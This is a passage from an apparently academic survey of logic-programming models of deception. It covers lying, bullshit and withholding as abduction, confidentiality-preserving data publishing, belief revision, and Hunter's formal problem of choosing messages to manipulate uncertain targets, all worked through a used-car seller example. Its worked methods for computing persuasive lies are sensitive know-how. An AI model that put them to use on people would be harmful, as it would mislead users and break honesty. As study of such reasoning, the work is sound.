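If `¬accident` is on her list of hypotheses, the only change that works is E = {serviced, ¬accident} and F = {¬serviced, accident}, which gives the answer set {serviced, ¬accident, reliable, buy}. She now has to tell two lies. Removing `accident` counted as withholding with the first buyer, but with the second it only keeps the story consistent, because putting `accident` back would contradict `¬accident`.

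Caminada observes that withholding information leads to missing inferences in classical logic but to wrong ones in a nonmonotonic logic. For example, a hearer who knows that Tweety is a bird, but is not told that she is a penguin, will presume that she can fly.

This follows from the procedure for finding answer sets. In a program with neither `not` nor "or", removing facts or rules never adds conclusions. So if such a program is consistent and does not support `buy`, no removal will make it do so.

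Silence can still help a seller keep a buyer who reasons this way from reaching a conclusion. Suppose the buyer has the rule `haggle ← accident`. If he doesn't hear about the accident, he has no reason to haggle. A job applicant who hides a criminal record benefits in the same way if the employer's rule is `reject ← record`.

Rules with "or" in the head allow withholding to do more, even without `not`. Consider a buyer who can see fresh paint on one door of the car:

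```
accident ; rust ← paint
paint
accident
```

The only answer set is {paint, accident}, because adding `rust` would make the set larger than necessary. If we remove `accident`, the program has two answer sets, {paint, accident} and {paint, rust}. A credulous buyer, who accepts anything that holds in some answer set, can now conclude `rust`, although nobody mentioned it. A cautious buyer, who accepts only what holds in every answer set, remains undecided. Withholding can therefore deceive a credulous buyer without negation as failure, but it needs negation as failure to deceive a cautious one.

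### Wrong conclusions and missed explanations

Sakama distinguishes two aims a dishonest agent can have. In deductive dishonesty, the agent misleads another agent into deducing wrong conclusions. In abductive dishonesty, the agent keeps the other from finding the correct explanation. Lying, bullshitting and withholding can serve either aim.

The garage story is deductive. The buyer starts from `serviced` and reasons forwards to `reliable` and then to `buy`. Abductive dishonesty becomes relevant when he has noticed something and wants to know why it is so. Return to the fresh paint, and suppose that this buyer knows two possible causes:

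```
paint ← accident
paint ← rust
```

He has two minimal explanations for the paint, adding `accident` or adding `rust`. The seller knows the right one is `accident`, but she says, "That was rust." If he believes her, he adds `rust` to his program, and `paint` follows. An accident is still possible, but he no longer needs one to explain the paint. If he also uses the rule `buy ← reliable, not accident`, the accident no longer prevents a sale.

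Whether "rust" is bullshit or a lie depends on what else she believes. K has no entry for rust, so by the definition she is bullshitting. But if she remembers that the door was sound before the accident, her program should include `¬rust`, and she would be lying.

She could also say, "This car has never been in an accident", which is a lie whatever she thinks about rust. A definition in Sakama and Inoue's *Abduction and Conversational Implicature* (2015) shows how the lie would work. A hearer can infer ψ as an explanation of φ if he believes φ, believes that ψ implies φ, and does not believe that ψ is false. The definition covers explanations of what a speaker says, but the same conditions make sense for something the hearer sees. Once the buyer believes `¬accident`, an accident fails the last condition, so he himself infers the only remaining explanation, rust, which is wrong.

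Saying "rust" does not have this effect. The buyer still believes that there is fresh paint and that an accident would explain it, and he has not come to believe that there was no accident, so by the definition an accident is still an acceptable explanation. The seller is relying on him to stop looking once he has one explanation, whereas the denial works even on a buyer who considers every possibility. The denial is riskier because it mentions what she wants to hide, but the formulas do not represent this risk.

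Silence is less likely to deceive the buyer once he has seen the paint. He still has both explanations and may pick the right one. Withholding would lead him to the wrong explanation only if he did not know that people repaint cars after accidents, because rust would then be the only cause he could think of.

We can write this as an extended abduction problem by adding the two `paint` rules to K, together with a goal:

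```
covered ← paint, not accident
```

The goal `covered` holds if the program explains the paint without an accident. The hypotheses are `accident`, which K contains, and `rust`, which it lacks. Removing `accident` alone leaves the paint unexplained, and adding `rust` alone leaves the accident in the program, so `covered` follows only if the deceiver does both. Because the paint is visible, she has to replace the belief she removes.

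An earlier paper by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, *A Logical Account of Lying* (2010), drew a related distinction between offensive and defensive lies, also called deductive and abductive lies. The distinction depends on the speaker's intention, so the words alone may not show which kind a lie is. If the seller wants to make the car look reliable and volunteers that a garage serviced it, the lie is offensive. Suppose instead that she topped up the oil to hide a leak, and the buyer asks why the oil is fresh. The same lie is then defensive, because she tells it to stop him from finding the leak.

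A speaker can also lead a hearer to a wrong explanation with a true statement. Sakama and Inoue give the example of a colleague who says he will be at the office this weekend. The hearer infers that the colleague has a lot of work, but he only wants to surf the internet.

### Publishing data without revealing secrets

The hospital in Inoue and colleagues' paper has a more respectable reason to mislead people, since it is protecting its patients' secrets. The paper describes its approach as using dishonesty as a security mechanism. If the hospital allows itself only deletions, it can withhold information but cannot lie or bullshit, so it cannot add the false record about Medi2, one of the three remedies for Pete.

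How much the hospital has to change depends on how its readers reason. One variant of the example adds the fact that Pete does not have flu, which leaves only the answer set in which he has AIDS. A reader who accepts only what holds in every answer set can therefore learn Pete's diagnosis from an entry that does not mention AIDS.

The hospital could protect Pete from that cautious reader by deleting the entry about flu. This would restore both answer sets, so AIDS would no longer follow. A credulous reader would still conclude that Pete has AIDS, because he has it in one of the answer sets, so the hospital would have to change his treatment records or the rule. *Confidentiality-Preserving Publishing of EDPs for Credulous and Skeptical Users* (Inoue, Sakama and Wiese, 2012) focuses on this difference between readers. EDPs are extended disjunctive programs, the general format that allows "or"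 in rule heads and both kinds of negation.

When the hospital is unsure of its audience, it is therefore safer to assume that readers are credulous, since anything it hides from credulous readers is also hidden from cautious ones. An unsure car seller, by contrast, is safer assuming that the buyer is cautious, because a story that works on a cautious buyer also works on a credulous one.

A hospital may have several secrets. In another version of the example, it also wants to conceal who is unable to work, and readers know that people with flu cannot work. Inoue and colleagues combine the secrets into one goal:

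```
leak1 ← ill(X, aids)
leak2 ← ¬able_to_work(X)
safe ← not leak1, not leak2
```

The names `leak1`, `leak2` and `safe` replace the paper's symbols, and X stands for any patient. The method then searches for a change that makes `safe` follow. Pete's case needs nothing more, because any of the three earlier remedies stops the program from deriving either illness for him. A reader then has no basis for concluding that he cannot work.

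Deletion can harm people whose secrets are not at stake. Suppose that the hospital has another patient, Ann, who takes both Medi1 and Medi2. The rule about AIDS or flu applies only if there is no record of Medi2, so it does not apply to her. If the hospital deletes her Medi2 record for some other reason, the rule applies, and readers conclude that she has AIDS or flu, even though everything the hospital has published about her is true. Caminada described the same effect with the penguin, but here nobody wanted anyone to believe anything about Ann.

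Inoue and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work on access control by Zhao and colleagues, which aims to avoid incorrect deductions. The better policy presumably depends on the data. A reader who wrongly believes that Pete takes Medi2 may do little harm, but one who treats patients based on the published records could do a lot.

### Learning rules for dishonesty

So far the deceiver has started with a theory of how the target reasons. In *Learning Dishonesty*, Sakama (2013) asks how people learn to deceive. Sakama observes that children behave dishonestly to manage problems in daily life, and considers how to model this learning with machine learning techniques. Sakama argues that people develop rules for dishonest acts and then refine them into more advanced ones.

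The paper points to structural similarities between dishonest reasoning and induction, which is the search for general rules that account for particular examples. In inductive logic programming, a learner typically starts with background knowledge and a set of examples, and looks for rules that, together with that knowledge, make the examples follow. The seller's search is similar, with her goal in place of the examples. Induction gives her rules that she can use again, whereas abduction usually supplies facts about a particular case.

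We can sketch how the car seller might learn. She hides the accident from one buyer, sells him a car, and adopts the rule

```
conceal(X) ← damaging(X)
```

which tells her to conceal anything damaging. The next buyer looks up the car's accident record and walks away. She could respond by giving up concealment, but she could also refine the rule:

```
conceal(X) ← damaging(X), not on_record(X)
```

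Now she conceals something damaging only if she knows of no public record of it. The new condition uses negation as failure, so it makes her vulnerable in the same way as her first buyer, who took the car because he had not heard of an accident. She will hide the next accident if she has not heard of a record, but if there is one, the buyer may find it.

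## Keeping the altered program consistent

Two of the eight changes the seller could make to K left both `serviced` and `¬serviced` in the program. They would have counted as successes without the consistency condition, because a contradiction entails every literal, including `buy`.

If contradictory programs could explain a goal, adding `serviced` to K would be enough to explain `buy`. The change that really produces a sale consists of that addition and two more steps, so it would no longer be minimal. The search would discard this change, the seller's only usable story, and return a contradictory program.

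The altered program must be consistent, but K need not be, so someone with inconsistent beliefs can still search for a consistent story. Sakama and Inoue treat the repair of an inconsistent program as extended abduction in which the aim is to stop a contradiction from following. In one of their examples, quakers are pacifists, republicans are not, and the program contains both `quaker` and `republican` as facts. Deleting any one of the two rules or two facts makes the program consistent, so there are four minimal repairs.

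### The draft, the messages and the buyer

The consistency condition covers the seller's draft of what the buyer should believe, so the search guarantees only that this draft is consistent. To deceive a real buyer, she also needs her messages to agree with one another and his program to stay consistent after he hears them.

If she takes all her statements from one answer set of one draft, they cannot clash. Trouble starts when she uses two drafts. Suppose that we add a rule and a constraint to K:

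```
reliable ← never_in_garage
← serviced, never_in_garage
```

Under the rule, a car that has never needed a garage must be sound. The constraint excludes any car that was serviced in a garage but has never been in one. If `never_in_garage` is a hypothesis, the seller has a second story, in which she adds `never_in_garage` and removes `accident`. The resulting program has the answer set {never_in_garage, ¬serviced, reliable, buy}. Each story is consistent on its own and leads to a sale. If she tells both to the same buyer, and he accepts the constraint, he cannot consistently believe both, even though neither statement is the negation of the other. She can tell them to two different buyers, provided that the buyers do not discuss what she told them.

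The definition of disinformation allows this sort of clash. K supports neither `reliable` nor `¬reliable`, so both can go on the seller's list of possible bullshit. She cannot use both in a single draft, but she can use one on Monday and the other on Tuesday.

The search does not examine the buyer's own program. Suppose that a previous owner has told him that no garage ever serviced the car, so his program contains `¬serviced`. The seller's draft is still consistent, and her one message, `serviced`, does not contradict anything else she says. But if he adds it to his program, he has a contradiction. A real buyer would presumably reject the claim or give up an older belief, and how he might do so is a question about belief revision. In the negotiation model of Sakama and colleagues, agents that update their programs add what they hear about matters they had left open, without testing whether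 the result is consistent.

### Making room for a lie

In the search on K, the seller had to put `¬serviced` and `accident` on her list of hypotheses by hand, so that the search could remove them. Sakama and colleagues describe a construction that finds the beliefs to set aside from a list of possible lies. It starts from a program P, a set A of hypotheses, and disinformation (L, B), where L contains the possible lies and B the possible bullshit. The construction has three steps:

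1. Collect every rule of P whose head contains the negation of a literal in L. Call this set I.
2. Take the rules in I out of P, and add them to the hypotheses along with the literals in L and B.
3. Add to P a set Φ of preferences between the hypotheses.

The result is what they call an abductive program with disinformation:

P_D = (P ∖ I) ∪ Φ, with hypotheses A_D = A ∪ I ∪ L ∪ B

To form a belief set, the agent now chooses hypotheses from A_D. If `¬serviced` stayed fixed in P, choosing the lie `serviced` would always produce a contradiction. Once `¬serviced` is optional, the agent can leave it out when she lies and include it when she does not. Leaving out an optional belief has the same effect as removing it, so the construction needs only ordinary abduction.

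The construction treats facts and longer rules alike. In the camera negotiation, the seller's belief that product B is of poor quality follows from a rule. When he lists the opposite claim as a possible lie, the whole rule becomes optional.

A rule becomes optional only if its head directly contradicts a possible lie. Suppose that the car seller also believed `old` and the rule `¬reliable ← old`. The lie `serviced` would then lead to `reliable`, which contradicts `¬reliable`. The rule about old cars would be in I only if she also listed `reliable` as a possible lie. Constraints have no head, so they are never in I, and a lie that violates one cannot be used while the rest of the program is fixed.

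### Ranking honesty, bullshit and lies

The preferences in Φ put the optional items in this order, from best to worst:

- rules that the agent already believes (I)
- hypotheses (A)
- bullshit (B)
- lies (L)

Sakama and colleagues justify the preference for honesty by appealing to an ethics in which rational agents try to be as honest as they can. They rank lies below bullshit because the agent believes a lie to be false, but merely has no grounds for bullshit.

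Harm does not affect this ranking. A seller who says the brakes are sound without checking them may do more damage than one who lies about the number of previous owners, but the model ranks the unchecked claim as preferable to the lie. The order is also an assumption about the agent, so someone modeling an unscrupulous seller could change Φ.

Sakama and colleagues state as a proposition that if S is a belief set of the original program, then S ∪ Φ is a belief set of the program with disinformation, and that if S is most preferred in the original, S ∪ Φ is most preferred in the new program. The claim about belief sets holds because choosing every rule in I, along with whatever hypotheses produced S, restores the original program with some preferences added. Having lies available therefore never removes an honest position that the agent had before, and a consistent program stays consistent.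 The next example shows why the claim about preference is harder to establish.

### Bullshit instead of a lie

An inconsistent program can become consistent with the help of disinformation. Sakama and colleagues illustrate this with three lines:

```
← not q
q ← p, r
¬p
```

The only hypothesis is `r`, the possible lie is `p`, and the possible bullshit is `q`. The constraint requires `q`, and the only rule for `q` needs both `p` and `r`. The agent can assume `r`, but she believes `¬p`, so the program has no belief set.

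The construction makes `¬p` optional and ranks the four hypotheses in the order `¬p`, `r`, `q`, `p`. The agent can satisfy the constraint by choosing `q` directly, which gives the belief set {q}, leaving out the preferences in Φ. She can also choose `p` and `r`, which imply `q` and give {p, q, r}. Sakama and colleagues pick {q} as the most preferred belief set because it uses only bullshit, while {p, q, r} uses a lie.

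Their verdict matches the stated aim of keeping lies to a minimum, but it does not follow from their printed rule for comparing choices. Under that rule, a choice Q₁ is preferred to Q₂ in either of two cases:

- Q₁ is contained in Q₂.
- Q₁ has a member outside Q₂ that outranks some member of Q₂ outside Q₁, and no such member of Q₂ outranks it.

The printed rule prefers {p, r} to {q} because the hypothesis `r` outranks `q` and `q` does not outrank `r`. In effect, the honest assumption `r` offsets the lie `p`. To get the intended result, we have to compare the lies first.

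### When every statement is a lie

The original three-line program has no belief set, so the labels in this example are also a problem because every literal qualifies as both a possible lie and possible bullshit.

We could therefore swap the labels, making `q` the possible lie and `p` the possible bullshit. No rule has `¬q` in its head, so `¬p` would stay fixed, and the agent could reach the belief set {¬p, q} by choosing `q`. Her claim would be the same as before, but it would now count as a lie. We could even put `q` in both L and B, which would make the preferences rank `q` below itself, although Sakama and colleagues say that the two sets never overlap.

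As with `← not buy` and K, the remedy is to assign the labels before adding the constraint. Without `← not q`, the program has two belief sets, {¬p} and {¬p, r}. Both contain `¬p`, so `p` is a lie, and neither contains `q` or `¬q`, so `q` is bullshit. This gives a reason for the labels that Sakama and colleagues use. Their negotiating agents follow the same order when making proposals, with the disinformation already in place before an agent adds a constraint requiring the outcome she wants.

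### The construction on the seller's program

We can now apply the construction to K. Its only belief set is {accident, ¬serviced}, so `serviced` and `¬accident` both qualify as possible lies. We put them in L and leave A and B empty. The set I then contains the facts `accident` and `¬serviced`, and P_D keeps the two rules:

```
buy ← reliable, not accident
reliable ← serviced
```

It also contains four preferences, which rank each of the two true beliefs above each of the two lies. (They are true as far as the seller knows.)

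About servicing, the seller can choose the truth, the lie or neither, and she has the same options for the accident. This gives nine consistent combinations. Only two of them lead to a sale:

| | `accident` | neither | `¬accident` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `¬serviced` | no sale | no sale | no sale |
| neither | no sale | no sale | no sale |
| `serviced` | no sale | sale | sale |

Adding the constraint `← not buy` leaves the belief sets {serviced, reliable, buy} and {serviced, ¬accident, reliable, buy}. The seller reaches the first by choosing {serviced} and the second by choosing {serviced, ¬accident}. The rule as printed selects {serviced} because it is a subset of the other choice. The seller therefore asserts `serviced` and omits `accident` rather than denying it, which would be a second lie that gained her nothing.

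The search on K returned this same draft. The ranking in Φ did not affect the choice, since both options contain the same lie and one adds another.

### Hiding something without being willing to deny it

The seller never says `¬accident`, but the construction works only because that literal is on her list of lies. If we remove it from the list, `accident` is no longer in I, stays fixed in the program and blocks the `buy` rule, so no belief set leads to a sale. In this model, a seller can keep quiet about an accident only if she is also prepared to deny it.

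Many people would hide something that they would never deny if asked. The definition has no separate list of things an agent is willing to withhold, but we could model these people by making `accident` optional directly, without adding `¬accident` to L.

The ranking does not cover withholding either. Suppose a garage did service the car and the seller knows it, so her program contains `serviced` instead of `¬serviced`. Her only possible lie is now `¬accident`. To get a sale, she leaves out `accident`, and the preferred belief set is again {serviced, reliable, buy}, which contains no lies or bullshit. Sakama and colleagues call a proposal honest when the belief set behind it contains no disinformation, so by their definition her proposal is honest, even though she conceals the accident to sell the car.

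### Two ways to measure a small change

The seller's program also shows a difficulty with the proposition's claim about preference. Suppose she has no goal, so we drop the constraint `← not buy`. According to the proposition, her ordinary beliefs, {accident, ¬serviced}, should be most preferred. But the empty choice is contained in every other choice, so under the printed rule, the most preferred choice is to believe nothing about the car.

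The difficulty arises because the printed rule measures how much the agent has chosen from her list of options, so it doesn't count dropping a belief as a step. Extended abduction does, because it measures change from K.

The difference can matter even when the agent has a goal. If we add `reliable` to the seller's possible bullshit and restore the constraint, the printed rule selects the choice {reliable}, with the belief set {reliable, buy}. This ranks above the garage story because bullshit is preferred to a lie. But she has also dropped `¬serviced`, which she did not need to do. The search on K instead found the change that adds `reliable` and removes only `accident`, leaving {¬serviced, reliable, buy}. The buyer hears the same thing in both cases, so the difference affects only the model of what the seller has in mind.

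One repair would be to minimize the number of lies first, then bullshit, then abandoned beliefs, and to use the agent's preferences among hypotheses only to break ties. The proposition would then hold in full, because keeping all of one's beliefs without any disinformation scores zero on all three counts. In the three-line example, the agent would still choose the bullshit `q` over the lie `p`, but she would also keep `¬p`.

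### Restoring consistency by adding beliefs

Each contradiction so far has disappeared because the agent left something out. In ordinary deductive logic there is no alternative, since an inconsistent set of beliefs stays inconsistent however much one adds to it. Programs with `not` are different, as Zhuang, Delgrande and colleagues show in *Reconsidering AGM-Style Belief Revision in the Context of Logic Programs*. ("AGM" refers to the standard theory of belief revision.) Their example concerns a professor called John:

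```
teach ← professor, not admin
professor
```

Professors teach unless they have an administrative post. John is a professor, and nothing shows that he has such a post, so the answer set is {professor, teach}. If we then learn that he does not teach and add the constraint `← teach`, the program has no answer set. We could remove the rule or the fact that John is a professor, but we could also add `admin`, which corrects the assumption that he has no administrative post. The rule would then no longer apply, and the answer set would be {professor, admin}.

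Sakama and Inoue give a similar example. A constraint rules out managers under 40 unless they are talented, and the program lists John as a 35-year-old manager. Either removing the fact that he is a manager or adding the fact that he is talented restores consistency.

Some repairs combine additions and removals. Zhuang and colleagues consider a program with two separate default conclusions:

```
a ← b, not c
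b
e ← f, not g
f
```

New information excludes both `a` and `e`. An agent could remove `b` and `f`, or add `c` and `g`. She could also remove `b` to get rid of `a` and add `g` to get rid of `e`. None of these repairs contains a smaller one that works, so all three are minimal.

Additions cannot make every inconsistent program consistent. For example, a program that contains the fact `a` and the constraint `← a` stays inconsistent whatever we add. Zhuang and colleagues give a general condition, which we can test by reading `not` as ordinary negation and each rule as an ordinary "if" statement. If no assignment of true or false to the atoms satisfies every line, additions cannot help. If one does, adding all the atoms it makes true produces a consistent program, though a smaller addition may be enough. John's program passes this test because every line holds when `professor` and `admin` are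 true and `teach` is false.

Passing the test is a weaker standard of consistency than having an answer set. *A New Approach for Revising Logic Programs* (2016), a shorter paper by the same researchers, points out that several earlier revision methods require only that a program pass the test. These methods would leave John's program unchanged, even though it has no answer set. That is not enough for the seller, who needs a program with an answer set that contains `buy`.

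When several additions would work, the agent has to choose. For example, given the rule `a ← not b, not c` and the constraint `← a`, adding either `b` or `c` restores consistency. In classical belief revision, an undecided agent can keep what the best candidates have in common. Here the two candidates share only the original rule, which is still inconsistent with the constraint.

Additions matter to a deceiver because she can tell a buyer new things but cannot delete anything from his program. Suppose that a buyer has looked at the car's service booklet and found no stamp:

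```
buy ← reliable, not accident
reliable ← serviced
stamped ← serviced, not new_booklet
← stamped
```

The buyer expects a serviced car to have a stamp in its booklet unless the booklet is a replacement. If the seller tells him only that a garage serviced the car, he derives `stamped`, which the constraint excludes, and his program has no answer set. If she adds that the booklet is new, the answer set is {serviced, new_booklet, reliable, buy}. He keeps all his beliefs and buys the car.

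The search on K could not have found this cover story, because K has no rule about booklets. To find it, the seller would have to know how this buyer reasons and include his rule, his constraint and the hypothesis `new_booklet` in her program. If she knows that the booklet is the original, the cover story is a second lie.

No cover story will work on a buyer who heard from the previous owner that no garage had serviced the car. His program contains the fact `¬serviced`, which contradicts `serviced` whatever else the seller tells him.

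## How the target takes in the message

The seller's draft contains `serviced`, omits `accident` and entails `buy`. To make the sale, she tells a buyer that a garage serviced the car and does not mention the accident. His beliefs afterwards depend on his own program and on how he handles what people tell him.

### Five buyers and one message

Suppose she sends `serviced` to five buyers, who hear nothing else from her and cannot question her. The first buyer's program consists of her own two rules:

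```
buy ← reliable, not accident
reliable ← serviced
```

When he adds `serviced`, his answer set becomes {serviced, reliable, buy}. His program is now identical to her draft, and he buys the car.

The second buyer has the same rules, but his neighbour told him about the accident, so his program also contains `accident`. The result is again {accident, serviced, reliable}. He believes the lie and concludes that the car is reliable, but he does not buy, because deleting `accident` from the seller's draft does not delete it from the buyer's program.

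The third buyer wants a service record before he will call a car reliable:

```
buy ← reliable, not accident
reliable ← serviced, record
```

His answer set becomes {serviced}, so he believes the lie too, but nothing follows from it. The seller was wrong about how he reasons, whereas with the second buyer she was wrong about what he knew. If she had known his rule, she could have claimed `record` as well, which would give {serviced, record, reliable, buy}. But a buyer who asks for a record presumably wants to see it, so she might need a forged booklet.

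The fourth buyer has her two rules and the fact `¬serviced`, which he heard from the previous owner. If he adds `serviced`, he has a contradiction.

The fifth buyer does not add `serviced` directly. He records that the seller said it, and he has a rule for when to believe her:

```
buy ← reliable, not accident
reliable ← serviced
serviced ← says(seller, serviced), not distrusted(seller)
distrusted(seller)
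```

The seller's message adds the fact `says(seller, serviced)`. Since the target distrusts her, the third rule does not apply, and he does not buy. Without the last line, he would derive `serviced`, `reliable` and `buy`, because `not distrusted(seller)` would hold and he believes anyone he does not distrust.

| Buyer | His program before the message | Answer set after the message | Does he buy? |
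|---|---|---|---|
| first | the seller's two rules | {serviced, reliable, buy} | yes |
| second | the two rules and `accident` | {accident, serviced, reliable} | no |
| third | the two rules, but `reliable` also needs `record` | {serviced} | no |
| fourth | the two rules and `¬serviced` | no consistent one, if he just adds the message | depends on how he resolves the conflict |
| fifth | the two rules, a trust rule and `distrusted(seller)` | {says(seller, serviced), distrusted(seller)} | no |

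### Hearing the opposite of what one believes

The fourth buyer's problem is one that logicians have studied in models of lying. In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, van Ditmarsch (2011) distinguishes three ways in which a listener might respond to a lie:

- He believes it, even at the price of inconsistency.
- He believes it only if he considered it possible before.
- He believes it and revises his other beliefs so that they stay consistent.

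These policies give different results only for the fourth buyer, because `serviced` contradicts nothing in the first three buyers' programs.

If the buyer believes the message even though it contradicts what he already believes, his program contains both `serviced` and `¬serviced`. It then has no consistent answer set, so under the definition used here for logic programs it entails nothing, and he does not buy. Van Ditmarsch uses a modal logic, in which a listener believes whatever is true in every situation he considers possible. The buyer considered only situations in which nobody had serviced the car, and the message rules all of them out. With no situations left, every statement meets the condition for belief, so he now believes everything, including that he should buy the car and that he shouldn't.

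A true statement can have the same effect. In *On the Logic of Lying*, van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues describe an agent who wrongly believes p and is then truthfully told that p is false. He too ends up believing everything, because the message contradicts his earlier belief.

If the buyer accepts only what he already considered possible, he ignores the message, and his answer set remains {¬serviced}. He may still wonder why the seller said it. Van Ditmarsch observes that a listener who already believed the opposite has to decide whether the speaker is mistaken, lying, or saying something she has no view on.

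If he revises his beliefs, he gives up `¬serviced` and adds `serviced`. His answer set is then {serviced, reliable, buy}, which puts him in the same position as the first buyer. Van Ditmarsch gives an extreme example from the film *The Invention of Lying*, set in a world where nobody has ever lied. A man with $300 in his account tells a bank clerk that he has $800. Her screen shows $300, but she concludes that the computer must be wrong, apologises and hands him $800.

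### The AGM postulates

Belief revision theory is mostly about the third response. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published its best-known standards in 1985, and the approach is called AGM after their initials. Katsuno and Mendelzon restated the standards in 1992 as six postulates, which Delgrande and colleagues list. In the table, φ stands for the old beliefs, γ for the new information, and φ ∗ γ for the beliefs after revision.

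| Postulate | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | φ ∗ γ implies γ | The agent believes the new information. |
| R2 | If φ ∧ γ is consistent, φ ∗ γ is equivalent to φ ∧ γ | If there is no conflict, the agent just adds it. |
| R3 | If γ is consistent, so is φ ∗ γ | Only contradictory information can make the agent inconsistent. |
| R4 | If φ₁ is equivalent to φ₂ and γ₁ to γ₂, then φ₁ ∗ γ₁ is equivalent to φ₂ ∗ γ₂ | Wording makes no difference. |
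| R5 | (φ ∗ γ) ∧ β implies φ ∗ (γ ∧ β) | Revising by γ and then adding β gives at least what revising by both together gives. |
| R6 | If (φ ∗ γ) ∧ β is consistent, φ ∗ (γ ∧ β) implies (φ ∗ γ) ∧ β | If β fits with the revised beliefs, the converse holds too. |

R1 is called the success postulate. The fourth buyer breaks it if he ignores the message, and he breaks R3 if he believes the message even when this makes his beliefs inconsistent. Only consistent revision can satisfy both R1 and R3.

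The postulates do not determine the result completely. An AGM operator in effect ranks the possible states of the world by plausibility, and after hearing γ the agent believes whatever holds in all the most plausible states in which γ is true. The postulates constrain this ranking so little that it can have only two levels, with the states that fit the agent's present beliefs on top and all other states tied below them. An agent with this ranking who hears something that conflicts with his beliefs will then believe only the new information and its logical consequences. If the fourth buyer reasoned like this, he would believe `serviced`, as the success postulate guarantees, but he would stop believing that serviced cars are reliable and so would not draw the conclusion the seller wants.

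### Choosing messages for an uncertain target

So far we have fixed each buyer's beliefs and computed his response. A real seller has to choose her message without knowing which buyer she faces. Hunter (2014), in *Belief manipulation and message meaning for protocol analysis*, turns this choice into a formal problem with three parts:

- an opponent model O, which is a set of pairs ⟨Ψ, ∗⟩, each combining a possible set of initial beliefs Ψ with a possible revision operator ∗
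- a sequence C₁, … , Cₙ, where each Cᵢ is the finite set of messages that the manipulator may send at step i
- a goal ψ, which the manipulator wants the target to believe

A solution is a sequence of messages φ₁, … , φₙ, with each φᵢ in Cᵢ. It is credulous if Ψ ∗ φ₁ ∗ … ∗ φₙ implies ψ for some pair in O, and skeptical if this holds for every pair in O. Earlier, these terms referred to some or all answer sets, but here they refer to some or all possible opponents.

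The problem is trivial if every operator in O satisfies the success postulate, because Ψ ∗ ψ then implies ψ whatever Ψ is. Asserting ψ is therefore a skeptical solution even if the manipulator knows nothing about the target's beliefs. If she has to send several messages, she should send ψ last, since a later message could make the target give it up. In the car example, the seller could assert `buy` without inventing a story about a garage.

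Hunter gives three reasons why this is often impossible or unwise. The manipulator may want to hide that anyone is trying to convince the target of ψ. If she stands to gain from ψ, her word is poor evidence for it. The medium may also restrict what she can say. For example, a website for used cars might have a box for service history but none for telling visitors that they want the car.

The second reason fits awkwardly with the rest of the model. A target who obeys the success postulate believes every message, however self-serving. Hunter also assumes that the target does not know who sent the messages or what the sender wants, so the target would have no basis for discounting them. The modeller can treat a claim as unpersuasive by leaving it out of the permitted messages, but must then decide what would persuade the target. Alternatively, the modeller could give the target an operator that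 sometimes rejects messages.

We can apply the definitions to the first two buyers if we use logic programs instead of Hunter's propositional formulas. Suppose the seller is talking to one man and doesn't know whether he has heard about the accident. Her opponent model contains both buyers, her only permitted message is `serviced`, and her goal is `buy`. The message persuades the first buyer but not the second, so it is a credulous solution but not a skeptical one.

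Suppose that she may also send `¬accident` as a second message. The first buyer's answer set becomes {serviced, ¬accident, reliable, buy}. The message contradicts what the second buyer believes, but if he keeps his beliefs consistent by favouring what he has just heard, he drops `accident` and ends up with the same answer set. The two lies together are then a skeptical solution. Denying the accident gained the seller nothing in her own draft, but it helps here because she is unsure what the buyer knows. If the second buyer instead rejects whatever contradicts his beliefs, these messages give her no skeptical solution.

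The kind of solution she needs depends on her situation. Hunter notes that a credulous solution is enough for an attack that exploits one weak link, and a seller with one car and many enquiries is in a similar position. With a single buyer, a credulous solution may fail, and the definition includes no probabilities she could use to judge how likely it is to work.

### Revision operators for logic programs

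The AGM postulates were designed for ordinary logic, but logic programs with `not` are nonmonotonic, so they violate R2. After the first buyer hears `serviced`, he believes `serviced`, `reliable` and `buy`. A neighbour then tells him about the accident. Since `accident` contradicts none of these beliefs, under R2 he should keep all three, but he stops believing `buy`. Delgrande (2010), in *A Program-Level Approach to Revising Logic Programs under the Answer Set Semantics*, makes the same point with a bird that turns out to be a penguin. He therefore sets aside the postulates that correspond to R2, R5 and R6 and keeps versions of the others.

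His operator revises a program P₁ by a program P₂, which here is the message. Ignoring the complications for longer sequences of messages, it works as follows:

1. Find an answer set of P₂, together with a smallest set of `not` assumptions needed to derive it.
2. Turn the literals in the answer set into facts, and turn each assumption `not p` into the constraint `← p`.
3. Keep as many rules of P₁ as possible without making them inconsistent with P₂ and the results of step 2.
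4. Compute the answer sets of everything that remains.

For the fourth buyer, P₂ is the single fact `serviced`, which relies on no assumptions. He can keep both of his rules but not `¬serviced`, so his answer set is {serviced, reliable, buy}, and he buys the car. The second buyer can keep everything, including `accident`, so he still doesn't buy.

The results are stranger when a message contains `not`. In one of Delgrande's examples, an agent believes `b` and `c ← not d`, and then receives `a ← not b`. On its own, the message has the answer set {a}, which holds only if `b` is absent. The operator preserves this answer set by dropping `b`, although nobody has said that `b` is false. The result is {a, c}. Earlier methods for updating logic programs would keep `b` and give {b, c}.

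Suppose, then, that the seller sends the second buyer her entire draft, including its rules:

```
buy ← reliable, not accident
reliable ← serviced
serviced
```

The draft's answer set is {serviced, reliable, buy}, and it relies on `not accident`. Step 2 adds the constraint `← accident`, so the buyer has to drop the fact `accident`, just as she did in her draft, and he buys. In effect, he forgets an accident he knew about because she tells him he would want the car if it had not had one.

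Delgrande anticipates the objection that people often want to keep their facts, and suggests giving protected facts a higher priority than the message. If `accident` is protected, the buyer's answer set is {accident, serviced, reliable}, and he does not buy. The operator seems better suited to one of Delgrande's intended uses, refining a program by adding special cases, than to modelling a conversation with a car seller.

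He also argues that a message should take priority as a whole, whereas most earlier methods compare individual rules. Imagine a buyer who sees that a car is cheap, then reads that cheap cars are unreliable, and finally hears that this car is reliable:

```
cheap
¬reliable ← cheap
reliable
```

Methods that look for rules with conflicting heads discard the second line, because its head contradicts the third. Delgrande uses an example with this structure to argue for discarding the oldest line instead, since that also restores consistency. His operator therefore discards `cheap`. That may be reasonable when the atoms are abstract letters, but this buyer would have to stop believing a price he can see.

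### Comparing models instead of rules

Delgrande and colleagues had earlier taken a different approach, comparing what programs mean and ignoring how they are written. Their operator uses SE models, which are pairs (X, Y) of sets of atoms, with X contained in Y. Y must satisfy every rule when we read `not` as ordinary negation. X must satisfy the simpler program we get by using Y to settle the `not` conditions, as in the check for answer sets. Y is an answer set if (Y, Y) is an SE model and (X, Y) is not an SE model for any smaller X.

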